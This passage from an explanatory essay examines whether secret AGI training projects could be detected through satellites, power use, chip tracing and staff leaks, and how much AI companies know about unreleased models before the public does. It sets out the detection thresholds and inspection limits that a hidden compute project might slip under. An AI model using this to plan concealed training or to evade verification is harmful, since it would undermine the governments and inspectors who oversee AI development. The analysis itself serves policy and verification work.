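| 5 × 10²³ | 145 | 0.23 MW | 64 | 0.15 MW |

New chips reduce the power needed by about a third. A thousandfold gain in the efficiency of the training method would reduce it far more, by cutting a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 5 × 10²³. That run would need 145 H100s, which use about as much electricity as 190 American homes.

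A longer run also needs fewer chips. Parshall calculates that performing 10²⁷ operations over two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. That assumes each chip does nearly 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second without interruption, about twice the rate in the table, so a real project would probably need more.

Ordinary progress could eventually produce the thousandfold gain. Parshall puts the current improvement in training methods at about threefold a year, and at that rate the gain would take a little over six years. If chips also do 1.6 times as much per watt each year, the power needed for a given result falls a thousandfold in about four and a half years. Under an agreement that restricted research, Parshall assumes methods would improve by only 50% a year, and the thousandfold gain would take 17 years.

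If a gain arrives over several years, governments have time to see which projects will soon be affordable, and the known companies would use the same methods in much larger runs. Byrnes's case is more worrying because the whole gain would come from one idea. Nobody knows which row of the table fits AGI, or whether any row does.

### What searchers can find

Large data centres are hard to hide because they have to get rid of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 it looks like ordinary air conditioning.

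The 10-megawatt figure comes from one test by Joshua Clymer of a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size and missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of those. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public does. A list of sites to check also helps find data centres. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how researchers combine satellite images with permits and other public documents, because existing lists vary in completeness and accuracy.

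Chips can also be traced, because a handful of companies make almost all of the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the buildings housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, about seven times as many as the 145,000-chip run needs.

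Large numbers of chips do go missing through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Direct evidence covers only about 300,000, and Epoch AI inferred the rest from indictments, press investigations and the resale market. Investigators had therefore noticed the trade but could not say where most of the chips were. Many are probably used for ordinary commercial work.

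Electricity use may reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall's smallest case is 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. Sacramento's electricity company has flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at up to 4,000 sites. That works out at about 24 kilowatts per site, close to the draw of the 16 chips. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80%.

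Parshall thinks a site of this size on its own meter would almost always be easy to identify, because AI training runs around the clock while most businesses close at night. Only 0.8% of a sample of larger buildings used power that steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic, noting that a load of 100 kilowatts falls among those of millions of ordinary commercial customers. The two views differ partly because Parshall assumes a government is searching the whole grid and following up suspicious cases in person, while Koopmanschap and Barten ask which sites would stand out without that effort.

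Both are less confident about detecting sites that somebody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. Parshall thinks power data alone would not reveal hidden sites and that inspectors would have to visit candidate buildings. In many of the cases Parshall considers, this would take roughly 30,000 visits, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make each year.

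*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers' records could help, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. None of these methods would find Byrnes's single graphics card, which uses less power than a kettle.

### People who know

A small project would be easier to find through its staff than through its equipment. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that AI research is hard to monitor because it may need only a personal computer, or just pen and paper for some of the theory. But he thought it would not be too difficult to identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in AGI, since they publish papers, speak at conferences and write to each other. He expected intelligence agencies to start watching them once respected scientists believed that superintelligence might be close. He also warned that agencies could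 watch the right people and still miss a breakthrough, because some breakthroughs are inherently hard to forecast.

Staff may also reveal the project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses whether an AI company could hide very fast progress, and lists the objection that leaks become more likely as more people know and as the secret gets bigger. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of revealing the project in a given year, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 26% with 30 people (1 − 0.99³⁰) and about 95% with 300. Byrnes's upper estimate of 30 person-years equals 30 people working for one year, so a project of the kind he describes would have a good chance of finishing before anyone talked.

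A leak is only useful if somebody believes it, and a stranger who reported that ten people had nearly built AGI on a few graphics cards would sound like many others who had been wrong. The essay's other objections, that foreign spies would find out and that developers may need customers to train powerful models, also apply better to large companies than to small groups.

### How likely a hidden project is to be found

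The most specific estimates concern governments. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence and check each other's data centres. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation and had to estimate whether either side could cheat.

*Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario, bases its main estimate on China competently diverting chips from a year before the agreement and the United States carrying out its side well. In that case, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the Americans "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The group says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain very uncertain.

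A small share of the world's AI computing can still be a large amount. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, or 0.25%. In 100 days it could do about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, more than three times as many as the 145,000-chip run. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose interview Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, argues that such a project could not keep up with the open ones, and that about 99% of AI computing sits in large data centres that governments could declare. This is reassuring if the concern is who reaches AGI first, but if some fixed amount of computing is enough for AGI, a project using the remaining 1% could still get there.

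The scenario gives a hidden project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. The chance of discovery could be lower than 90%, because an undetected project might still be too slow. For example, a project with a 30% chance of staying hidden and a 30% chance of then being fast enough would have a 9% chance of success. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain from cheating anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the hidden project failed. This is a good reason to expect more attempts, though it doesn't make each one more likely to succeed.

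Parshall gives the clearest figure for how soon a secret project would be found. The inspections in that plan should have a 95% chance of finding at least one site of a hidden network within the two-year target. If the hazard rate of discovery is constant, half of all such projects would be found within about five and a half months. But a 100-day training run would have about a one-in-three chance of being caught before it finished. The chance is higher if inspectors can also find the site during construction.

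All of these estimates depend on governments having agreed to search and to let inspectors in. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including some aimed at hidden projects, but these too are meant for countries that have accepted such limits. Kokotajlo's team gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Without an agreement, a private group that trains a model on 145 chips may have no duty to tell anyone, and its electricity use would give neighbours no particular reason to suspect AGI.

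## What AI companies know before the public does

Governments may struggle to find a secret AGI project. The public knows which major companies are trying to build AGI, but doesn't see their latest results. If the first AGI is an unreleased model that its developer uses internally, staff could work with it for weeks or months before anyone else hears of it.

### From internal use to release

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in 2023, according to Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* It kept the reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months, until September 2024. Sometimes outsiders can't tell how long the gap was even after the release. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released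 two versions, one about seven months before he wrote and the other about three months before, so the gap could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after the company's first 24-hour review to check that a model was unlikely to damage its own systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, though an accidental leak had already revealed its existence, according to the developer blog post *Claude Mythos* (alexcloudstar, 2026). Anthropic had published a Risk Report in February, but the most capable model it discussed was the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's policy requires these reports to cover an internal model only if the company decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

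A company can also announce what a model has done without releasing it. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when an unreleased model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and again in October 2026 with its 722 mathematics manuscripts. Each time, outsiders learned how good the model was at mathematics but could not test it on anything else.

Buck, who drafted the post on inside information, guesses that working at a leading AI company is about as useful as seeing public information and rumours 2.5 months early. Company staff he asked typically gave similar answers. He is well connected, so most people would probably gain more from working at one. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and employees usually have to wait like everyone else for news from other companies.

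When progress is faster, the same gap in time means a larger gap in ability. If time horizons double every seven months, a model 2.5 months ahead has a horizon about 28% longer. If they double every 3.6 months, the same lead makes the horizon about 62% longer.

Competition currently pushes companies to release models quickly. Buck expects this to change if AI speeds up one company's research so much that the company pulls well ahead, because it could then keep its best model to itself without falling behind. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* also warns that the most capable models could become invisible to the public and policymakers. Outsiders would then have less information about these models at the time they most needed it.

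### What outsiders could work out in 2026

Revenue was one indirect sign available to outsiders. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' combined revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth did. For example, if a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and its rival grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

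In June 2026 Anthropic released internal figures in *When AI builds itself*, reporting that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagreed with it.

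Even if Kwa was right, doubling researchers' productivity would not double the pace of AI progress. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. If labour doubles and computing doesn't, methods improve about 1.4 times (√2) as fast. If better methods account for half to two-thirds of progress, and growth in training compute for the rest, overall progress speeds up by only 21% to 28%. Kwa's figure was a minimum, so the true effect could have been much larger, but the published code figures were not strong evidence that progress would double.

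According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one either. People who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off step. Scores for newer, unreleased models made that much harder to argue, but only people inside Anthropic had them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

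METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. However, it learned when each had become available to most employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models.

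METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for errors in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

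METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more a year earlier. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

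In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra reached a similar number by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the productivity it would require. Methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. Squaring that gives four to nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the figure at perhaps ten, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The agreement is interesting but not strong confirmation, because the model is very simple and people judge their own productivity poorly.

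Readers can't check most of what persuaded METR. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry, especially for people who think AI is already moving too fast, but without the evidence on bottlenecks, outsiders are less able to judge whether the speed-up will continue. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

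METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These estimates are too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, but readers who saw "not yet" would have thought they had more time than if Anthropic had written "roughly two".

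In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier report, Anthropic's February Risk Report, for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Anthropic's staff had better data sooner than the public, but they were also unsure how to interpret it. In April the company attributed Mythos Preview's unusually large gains to factors other than AI's help with research, but it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. By October staff still had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

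### Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's research agents

When Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so the announcement was partly a forecast. Announcing a forecast could give more lead time than waiting for a measurement, but outsiders cannot check when a company first expected something.

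In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning AI that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) looked at tasks given to agents that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that agents completed 46% of these without help in October, up from 23% in March.

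The agents' success rate varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. The trend in the overall rate is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. The rate understates progress if they assign harder tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which tasks suit agents. But the figures come from actual work, so they avoid some of the problems with benchmarks.

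### What companies have to disclose

Companies sometimes share findings with a government but not the public. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to recent findings about weaknesses in cryptography. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. That month, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Secrecy is easy to justify here because publishing a weakness could help attackers, but it also leaves outsiders unable to judge how large an advance the AI had made.

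No law required the companies to tell the public more. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use and a report on each new model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

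Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for only six weeks before announcing it, so a quarterly summary might have reached the state after the public announcement. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by nearly 80% between summaries. The law also defines catastrophic risk by large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A company would not have to include a sudden doubling in the pace of research in a summary unless it thought the doubling created such a risk.

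The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess the risks of their most powerful models during development and send the EU's AI Office a report, normally by the time they put a model on the market. The Act also requires companies to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after they learn that it will. Officials may therefore learn that a large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do. These rules may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach.

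None of these rules requires a company to tell the public that an unreleased model exists, how it scores or how fast research is going. Companies voluntarily disclosed much of what outsiders learned in 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company had no duty to reveal.

Outside testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined AI agents used inside the companies. But in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one person said that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" to keep their access. METR acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

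### Attempts to slow down

On 28 July 2026, before METR published its evidence, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow AI down, but someone would still have to decide when to use them.

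In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. He had seen Anthropic's internal data, but most readers had to decide whether to trust the head of a company with a large financial interest in AI policy. Mowshowitz thinks readers should have taken such warnings more seriously, since people with inside information had already been saying that the situation was grim.

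In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing the frontier more generally. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. If Buck is right about the value of inside information, the embedded evaluators would get about two and a half months of notice, but the public would benefit only if the evaluators were free to report what they saw.

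David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The companies' stake in the rules is a good reason to check their evidence independently. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see what the company redacted without revealing it to competitors.

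Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Much of the work that leads to better models continues during the delay, because Anthropic has not stopped its smaller-scale research.

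Lifland also thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

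Delaying a model's release as a precaution could give outsiders less warning. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand AI and react in time. Delaying training does not widen that gap in the same way, but delaying release does unless the company publishes what the model can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.
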